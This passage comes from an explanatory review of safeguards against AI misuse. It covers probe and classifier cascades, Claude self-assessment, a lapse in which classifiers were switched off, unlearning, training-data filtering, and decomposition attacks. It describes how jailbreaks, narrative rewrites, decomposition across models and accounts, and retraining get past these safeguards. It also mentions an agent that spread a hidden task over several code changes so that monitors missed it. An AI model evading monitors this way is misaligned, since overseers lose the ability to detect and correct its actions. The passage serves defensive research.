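If the probe scores 2 and the classifier scores −4, the combined score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. A low classifier score can correct a mistaken probe score, but a high probe score still raises the result when the classifier detects no harm. If the probe's score never passes the threshold, the exchange continues without a second check.

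Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The plain two-stage system had flagged 0.036%.

The probe takes almost no computation, so the formula reduces to about 0.055 · c₂, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction that the researchers report. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction was about fortyfold. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with this system would add about 1% to computation, whereas the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

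Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. It worked on more than five of the eight questions but not all of them, so the researchers report no universal jailbreak. It would count as universal under the broader definition, which requires success on only most questions.

The evidence that the new system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. Its rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 attempts is the lowest of the four systems tested, but one discovery is too few to establish small differences between systems. If the new system were as easy to break as the plain two-stage cascade, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about half the time. Experts also later broke the two-stage cascade, even though its own bounty had found no attack that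 got answers to all eight questions.

### Screening by topic

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first classifier for biological risk checks only whether content is related to biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the content it selects. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, screens for harmful exchanges from the start.

A topic is easier to define than a harm, and a topic filter does not need examples of jailbreaks. It still works when an attacker uses a persona or a fictional scenario, as long as the conversation is recognisably about biology. But it also has to escalate every biology student's harmless questions, so e can never fall below the topic's share of traffic. This may be acceptable for biology, but it would be expensive for cybersecurity, because attack requests resemble ordinary programming requests, which make up much of the traffic. A topic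 filter can also miss an attack that hides its subject behind code words.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), centres on the difficulty of separating attacks from programming. The researchers trained probes on the representations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. The published tests cover only prompts, not answers.

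Their cascade has two thresholds. It passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. This avoids rechecking obvious attacks, but the probe's errors outside that middle range go uncorrected. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe cannot block an exchange unless the text classifier also checks it.

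Deferring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash alone. The margins of error overlapped, and the error measure weights a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Kramár and colleagues found that long prompts, such as those containing a whole codebase, were a serious problem for probes. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the result. If it takes the highest score instead, a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. Their preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and then uses the highest average.

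| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe with 20 components, highest scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Preferred probe, highest window average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

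The preferred probe was trained only on short prompts. Training another kind of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Google's and Anthropic's designs both average over a short stretch of text, which reduces isolated false alarms without hiding a harmful passage.

As the last column shows, the preferred probe still missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative, twice as many as Flash. It also missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. A cascade helps with such attacks only when the probe's result is uncertain enough to trigger a check by a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

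### Having the model judge its own conversation

Even the larger classifier in a cascade is usually smaller than the model it guards. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers could use more powerful models to find subtle problems. Zhang and colleagues take this approach with self-assessment, in which Claude judges its own conversations. Claude caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged.

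Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason for its assessment.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) reports that the system adds less than 2% to computation and describes how Anthropic trained it. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, wrote example assessments based on the full safety rules, and Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to produce similar ones. The loss applied only to the assessment, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful conversation. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward assessments for correct format, correct judgments about the harm and the refusal, and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

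凤凰网 reports two results on whether a defence can cover harms its builders did not include. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude caught nearly as many of those cases as before, and still found 80% to 90% or more of the fraud. Circuit breakers had often protected a Llama model much less well against unfamiliar categories. The share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. A capable model apparently applies its general understanding of harm to the task, although the stronger classifier's judgments may still define which answers count as correct.

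The main objection is the loss of independence. As O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, a small external classifier may reason poorly, but it is isolated from the persona or argument that persuaded the main model to cooperate. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

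A probe shares part of this weakness because it depends on the guarded model's representations. Self-assessment also depends on the model's judgment, which an attacker may be able to address directly in the prompt. According to 凤凰网, blocking attacks in real time with self-assessment lowered their success rate only from 79% to 54%. The site attributes the small reduction to feedback, since a blocked attacker learns which message caused the problem and can try another.

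Anthropic instead uses the assessments afterwards, when attackers do not know they have triggered one. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. Grouping also makes a 1% false alarm rate manageable. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations in a day would have about a one in a thousand chance of receiving three or more flags. But a security researcher might receive many more flags, because similar work would keep causing the same mistake.

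Since Anthropic began using self-assessment in June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, Zhang and colleagues report. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. A check that uses context can therefore be useful even if it isn't independent of the model it checks. But these checks find harm only after the model has answered, so they work better against campaigns that continue for days than against a single request for a weapon protocol.

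### Traffic that never reached a classifier

Every result so far assumes that the classifier runs on every exchange. If it checks a share k of harmful exchanges and catches a share d of those it checks, the system blocks a share k · d of all harmful exchanges. Better training raises d but not k, and an attacker who finds an unchecked route to the model does not need to jailbreak the classifier.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind, described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 contractors generated some 133 million exchanges there, and most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors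 had vetted the contractors, but many vendors had no screening that would have stopped someone seeking chemical or biological weapons.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody who might have noticed the problem saw the flagged exchanges. A second monitor would not have helped if it depended on the same setting. Red-teaming the guarded version of the model would not have revealed the gap either, because the classifiers worked normally there. A developer could look for such gaps by comparing the number of exchanges each model handles with the number its classifiers score, provided the two counts come from separate systems.

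Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and that deliberate red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Widespread misuse therefore seems unlikely, but the review depended on a model's ability to recognise harmful conversations long after they took place.

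In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying implication is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. The same disclosure described a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that they had avoided them altogether.

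Anthropic has started to close some of these routes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still under construction in August 2026, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weakened safeguards. When customers do not let Anthropic keep their conversations, the company cannot search them for misuse spread across many requests. A tool that entered public testing in November 2026 looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

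## Unlearning and leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A classifier protects only the traffic it checks, while a model without dangerous knowledge would be safer however people access it or word their requests. Developers can try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, or leave it out of the training text.

### Removed knowledge and hidden knowledge

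A model that fails every question about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but hard to reach. Someone can recover hidden knowledge by finding the right prompt or training the model a little further.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal using the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Imagine that the right answer were 1949 and the model had learned that instead. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. If Y is the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure, the condition is

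I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely beforehand, weights that settled the question would carry one bit of information about it, and weights that gave no clue would carry none. The definition covers only facts that a model could not guess from its other knowledge. Researchers cannot calculate this quantity for a real model, so they need indirect tests.

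### How RMU works

Many of those tests concern RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Publishing questions about real weapons would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors, components and neighbouring topics.

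RMU changes how the model represents hazardous text. Let h_old(t) and h_new(t) be the representations of a token t, at one chosen layer, in the original model and in the model being trained. The losses are

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c · u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text
L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text
L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. Suppose each representation has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and c is 10. The target is then (6, 8). A hazardous token with representation (3, −1) has a loss of 9 + 81 = 90, and training might move it to (6, 7), where the loss is 1.

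RMU moves the model's representations of all hazardous text towards the same long vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. It updates the weights of only three layers, so it takes little compute even on larger models. Representation rerouting, the circuit breaker method that grew out of RMU, has no fixed target.

Li and colleagues took hazardous text from biology papers and GitHub documents, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. They did not train on the test questions, but the question writers had used these biology papers, so the test is closer to the training data than a new biological hazard would be.

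The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

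Accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while general scores barely changed. Of three older methods, the one that worked best on the biology questions reduced Zephyr's score only to 43.8%, and Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell sharply to 1.43. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to that on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a fair substitute for more dangerous material.

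The averages don't show that RMU also removed related knowledge that students and defenders need, such as introductory virology and computer security. The researchers did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The biology scores are also suspiciously low. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right. A model that merely lacked the facts could still choose the longest answer, so a score near 31% suggests that RMU disrupts the model's handling of any question that sounds like dangerous biology. In support of this reading, *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forgotten field, in an otherwise harmless question, can make such models malfunction.

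### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues found evidence that RMU did more than change the model's answers. Linear probes on the unlearned models' representations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that had broken the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps got only gibberish from an unlearned version after 2,500 steps, but the researchers tried just two prompts and an early form of the method.

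Neither result proves that the knowledge was removed. A probe can only detect what appears in the representations, and a fact can remain in the weights without appearing there. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU models pass the probe test even though other researchers have jailbroken them with prompts written by hand.

An obvious alternative is to train the unlearned model on the forgotten material and see how quickly its accuracy returns. But the model might simply be learning the material again, and nobody knows how fast that should be. Deeb and Roger solved this by testing facts that the retraining did not include:

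1. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them.
2. They divided the facts at random into a larger set T and a smaller set V.
3. They trained the unlearned model on T and tested it on V.

No one can work out the year of an event in V from the years of the unrelated events in T. If the model answers questions about V correctly after training on T, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Training on T can bring them back because unlearning taught the model to suppress such facts in general, and T contains enough examples to undo that.

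To check this reasoning, the researchers ran a control experiment with invented names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen this information and trained it on part of the list. On the rest, it scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T / accuracy of the original model on V after the same training

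If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the rate would be 72/80, or 90%. The rate cannot fall to zero on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed would still score 25%. In this example, that would be a rate of 31%.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama-3-8B, using historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. With 628 facts in T, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%.

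When the researchers taught a model the invented birth years and then applied unlearning, however, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing. Experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them can therefore make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

The test can prove that knowledge survived but not that it is gone, because training on some facts might not uncover the others if a method hid each fact in a different way. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which researchers cannot divide into independent pieces.

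*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also found that unlearning largely hides knowledge instead of erasing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

Hiding dangerous knowledge may still be worthwhile for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Li and colleagues argue that the company can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers, just before deploying the model, so attackers cannot retrain the final version. But attackers can still search for prompts that reach the hidden knowledge. RMU therefore works much like circuit breakers here, making attacks harder without the guarantee that made unlearning attractive.

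### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why changing a model's answers is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean, intending to remove its Korean, and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its predictions nearly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages.

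Judging by its output, the bilingual model had lost its Korean, but it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model when the researchers trained both on Korean text. A model trained from random weights to match the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept traces of Korean that no longer affected its predictions.

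Distillation may offer a way to make unlearning last. It trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues apply an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distil it into a student that starts with random weights. The teacher no longer displays the unwanted ability, so the student has little chance to learn it. The method needs examples of unwanted material equal to less than 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

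Training a student from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, and α and β control the damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. Distillation then repairs the student's useful abilities. A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation used for retraining.

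That result comes from small models and easily separated abilities, such as Korean, or multiplication and division. On WMDP, the researchers shrank the weights of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter before distilling it. This consistently made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A developer with more resources could test that explanation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and unlearning beforehand would add little to their costs.

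An unlearning method that resists retraining may still fail in other ways. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one such method, but cautions that its tests do not cover every way of recovering the removed knowledge and that developers may trust unlearning too much.

### Unlearning the route to a harmful answer

*JPU*, a method from January 2026, uses unlearning specifically against jailbreaks. Its designers first examined a model that had been trained with an earlier unlearning defence. In the middle layers, successful jailbreaks relied mostly on weights that the defence had not changed. Towards the final layers, the model's activity became more like its activity on plainly worded harmful requests. The defence had blocked only one of the ways the model could arrive at a harmful answer, and the jailbreaks used others.

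JPU, short for Jailbreak Path Unlearning, repeats three steps as it trains:

1. It tries a changing collection of jailbreaks on the current model, keeps those that the model does not reliably refuse, and creates variations of them.
2. It traces which connections contribute most to an agreeable opening word, "Sure", in response to these jailbreaks. It leaves out connections that ordinary tasks also need.
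3. It adjusts the remaining connections so that the model refuses and its representations move towards those of safe responses. A further loss preserves general ability.

The designers tested the defence on jailbreaks from six methods. Among earlier unlearning defences, CKU did best on this test.

| Defence | Attack success on Llama-2-7B | Attack success on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 21.2% | 16.4% |
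| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| CKU | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 12.2% |

JPU cut the success rate by four fifths on the older model but by only a quarter on the newer one. In one of the other tests on Llama-3-8B, CKU did slightly better.

JPU trains the model to refuse, using known kinds of jailbreak to find which connections to change. Despite its name, it does not try to erase what the model has learned about weapons or fraud. It is therefore closer to adversarial training than to RMU. The choice of "Sure" assumes that harmful answers begin by agreeing, which an attacker may be able to avoid. The useful finding is that different attacks converge late in the model, so a defence has fewer places to cover there.

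### Filtering the training text

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is meant to keep a model from learning facts that unlearning would only hide. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter is a cascade, like those that check live traffic. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, and more than 90% of the text passes this way. A small classifier can then examine the rest and return harmless documents to the collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

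The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. For one version of the model, they used the classifier in the final stage of training, which roughly halved the number of documents removed there.

To prevent shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer, O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge slightly more. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

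Filtering was far more durable than earlier safeguards, which had failed after at most a few hundred steps of further training on harmful text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the scientific papers. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

Retraining for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. However, nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

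In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly interrupted the training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The experiment targeted ordinary medical knowledge, so it tests the method's durability but not its effect on weapons knowledge in particular.

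Teaching a model false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added these versions to the training text. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the user supplies the information

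A model does not need to remember a fact that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the passage. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the passages, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given the passages.

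How serious this is depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who already has the passage gains little from a model that repeats it, but a capable model could do more, such as combine several papers or find the error in a failed experiment. Many assistants can now also search the web, so a model may be able to look up facts it lacks.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting their own models could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use research only for users they trust. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers, while everyone else would use the same model without access to the database.

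### Filtering passages and setting knowledge apart

Filtering whole documents discards much harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Dangerous details also appear inside otherwise harmless documents, so a developer has to either discard the whole document or keep the details.

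In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, so the rest of a document can stay in training. They acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to sort even at this level, but they consider filtering safer than relying on safeguards added after training. A developer who later wants a version with the dual-use knowledge can train it back in at reasonable cost, though Rathi and Radford expect this to remain expensive for an attacker.

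According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they also found that filtering has a larger effect on bigger models. This is encouraging, because bigger models might be expected to learn more from the few hazardous passages that a filter misses. But the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

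Shilov and colleagues take a different approach to imperfect labels. They let the model learn the unwanted knowledge, but confine it to a small set of weights that they can delete afterwards. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking or SGTM, treats training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
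- Text without a confident label updates all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

SGTM handles unwanted text that the labels miss better than filtering does. A filter leaves that text in training, and the whole model learns from it. With SGTM, the reserved weights already specialise in the unwanted subject, so the missed text mostly updates them, and the developer later deletes them along with most of what the model learned from that text. In experiments that removed Spanish from small bilingual models, less knowledge of Spanish leaked into the other weights as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

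The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general ability, the SGTM model retained less biology than models trained on filtered text, even when a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

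They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model does. An RMU model needed 13 million tokens. The SGTM model needed 92 million, as did a model trained with strict filtering. A model trained with only biology articles filtered out needed 85 million. SGTM therefore seems to be about as durable as filtering and to waste less useful text, though nobody has shown this on a model large enough to be dangerous.

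*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) rejects removal for dual-use subjects, because hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causes. It instead places a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, so that the model can learn both the science and which parts of it to withhold. This preserves more of the model's usefulness, but a jailbreak could still extract the hazardous knowledge because the model still has it.

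### Which harms depend on missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small number of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads. It works less well on tendencies, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests, because these don't require any particular fact. In other groups' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it, perhaps because a model needs to train on some harmful text to recognise and refuse it.

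Biological weapons are therefore a good target, since an amateur would need specialised facts to make them that most people never use. Developers of models that work with genes and proteins already filter their data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. Later training on the missing genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, so the protection is limited here too.

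Hacking is a much harder case. RMU lowered scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions almost to chance, but those questions mostly test whether a model knows tools and techniques and can interpret short pieces of code. A model that can read a large program and find its bugs has much of the skill needed to attack it, and removing that skill would make the model worse at programming. Li and colleagues also warn that removing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

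Fraud depends even less on special knowledge. Writing a convincing message while posing as a bank employee takes fluent prose and some understanding of what worries people, and a general assistant needs both for ordinary work. Even if a developer filtered every known scam out of the training data, the model could still write a new one.

More capable models may also work out facts that a filter removed. A model that knows ordinary virology thoroughly could infer some of what the removed papers contained. The filtered models in these experiments were too small to test this, and too weak to plan a long project or search for the missing information.

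Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After release, their developers cannot watch for misuse, recall copies or make users run a classifier. A few steps of further training can undo refusals, and even training on harmless data can undo circuit breakers. Of the safeguards tested so far, only those applied during the original training or during distillation into a new model have substantially slowed relearning.

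Not all developers filter for these hazards yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text, but leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

Companies that keep their weights private need data filtering less, because they can also use classifiers and monitoring. But filtering would still have helped during the eleven months when Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, because a model that never learned dangerous information lacks it whether or not classifiers are running.

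## Harm assembled from requests that look harmless

Most of the defences described so far check one request, answer or conversation at a time. Even if they all work perfectly, someone can still cause harm by asking several acceptable questions and combining the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as splitting a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter.

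When someone splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless, no single answer belongs to H. This decomposition is not strictly a jailbreak, because the model gives only help that its developer meant it to give.

### Decomposition and disguise

An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a single prompt, which exchange classifiers can often detect, or lead the model towards it over several turns. In both cases the model eventually writes something harmful, so a check on its output might catch it. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish these disguised requests from decomposition, where the guarded model never writes the harmful text and the attacker assembles it alone or with another model.

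Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who use two models. A leading model is capable but refuses harmful tasks, while a weaker open model accepts them but often does them badly. Many harmful projects have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is malicious, so the attacker can give the difficult part to the leading model and the malicious part to the weaker one. When the task was to write software with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, but neither exceeded about 3% alone, even when the attacker split the task into steps.

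The gain was smaller for some other pairs, and GPT-4 judged the results on machine-written exercises, so the exact rates may not apply to real projects. But better refusals would not have helped, because the leading model's part of the work was harmless and an attacker can run the weaker model on a private computer, where no company can monitor it.

### Measuring what the answers reveal

An attack success rate cannot measure this danger, because it counts harmful answers and there are none. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how far a set of answers moves an attacker towards the solution of a forbidden question. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct solution beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

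leakage = p′ · log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the factor p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. If one attacker's confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.009, both have become nine times as confident, but the second still doesn't know the answer. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. If the model tells attackers only what they already knew, p′ equals p and the leakage is zero.

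The researchers tested decomposition on WMDP questions about biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. It leaked more information on average than PAIR, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewords a request, and set off the filter less often, though one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant. Being more confident in a multiple-choice answer is still far from being able to make a weapon.

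### The cost of limiting leakage

A developer might try to guarantee that no answer leaks more than a small amount ε on average, even to the best-prepared attacker. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage over k questions is then at most

k · ε + D

where D accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero if they are independent. To keep the total below 0.5 over 100 independent answers, the developer would need ε = 0.005.

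One way to meet such a limit is to withhold answers at random. If an unprotected answer could leak at most m, the system gives the model's answer with probability

t = min(ε / m, 1)

and otherwise returns nothing. With m = 0.5 and ε = 0.005, t is 0.01, so the system withholds 99 answers out of 100. Honest users who ask questions covered by this rule lose 99% of the benefit too.

A cleverer mechanism could do better, but only up to a point. For an honest user who wants to learn something, the paper shows that

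usefulness ≤ ε + U + V

U is how much of what the honest user wants to know would still be unknown to someone with the solution to the forbidden question, and V is how far the answer supports harmless conclusions about that question. The bound uses whichever forbidden question and attacker make U + V smallest. A question about baking bread has a large U, so the limit hardly matters. A vaccine researcher may need almost the same facts as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous, in which case U is small.

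Data privacy has a similar history. Removing names from a dataset did not reliably protect the people in it, because an unusual combination of other details could still identify them. Researchers responded with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to make the same change, from censoring individual items to limiting what people can infer from many.

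Nobody can calculate these limits for a real chat assistant, since that would require a list of forbidden questions and an estimate of what every attacker already knows. The theorems also concern a mechanism that treats all users alike and has no access to their earlier questions. A developer who keeps a history, or knows who the users are, has more information to use in a defense.

### Adding up weak evidence

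Suppose that one user in a million is assembling a weapon, and that each of this user's requests is twice as likely to come from such a person as from an honest one. A single request is almost worthless as evidence. But if the requests are independent, the odds that the user is dangerous after n of them are about

2ⁿ / 1,000,000

which is roughly even after 20 requests. If the user spreads the same 20 requests over four accounts, each account has only five, and the odds for each are about 32 in a million.

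A sequential monitor evaluates all the requests and actions so far in a single conversation or agent task each time a new one arrives, and flags the task if together they point to a harmful goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* rates monitors by the share of attacks they catch at a chosen false alarm rate. That share alone does not show how much help the attacker received before the alarm.

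Giving a monitor a longer history may not be enough to catch this kind of harm. The benchmark paper describes an experiment by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and the one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

### Monitoring accounts and organisations

Account-level analysis combines separate conversations, and sometimes separate accounts that share payment details or network addresses, so it requires stored data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping conversations for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it had not kept before. Anthropic gives the example of an attack that sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one request, a pattern that can't be seen in any single request. Anthropic then deletes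 the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

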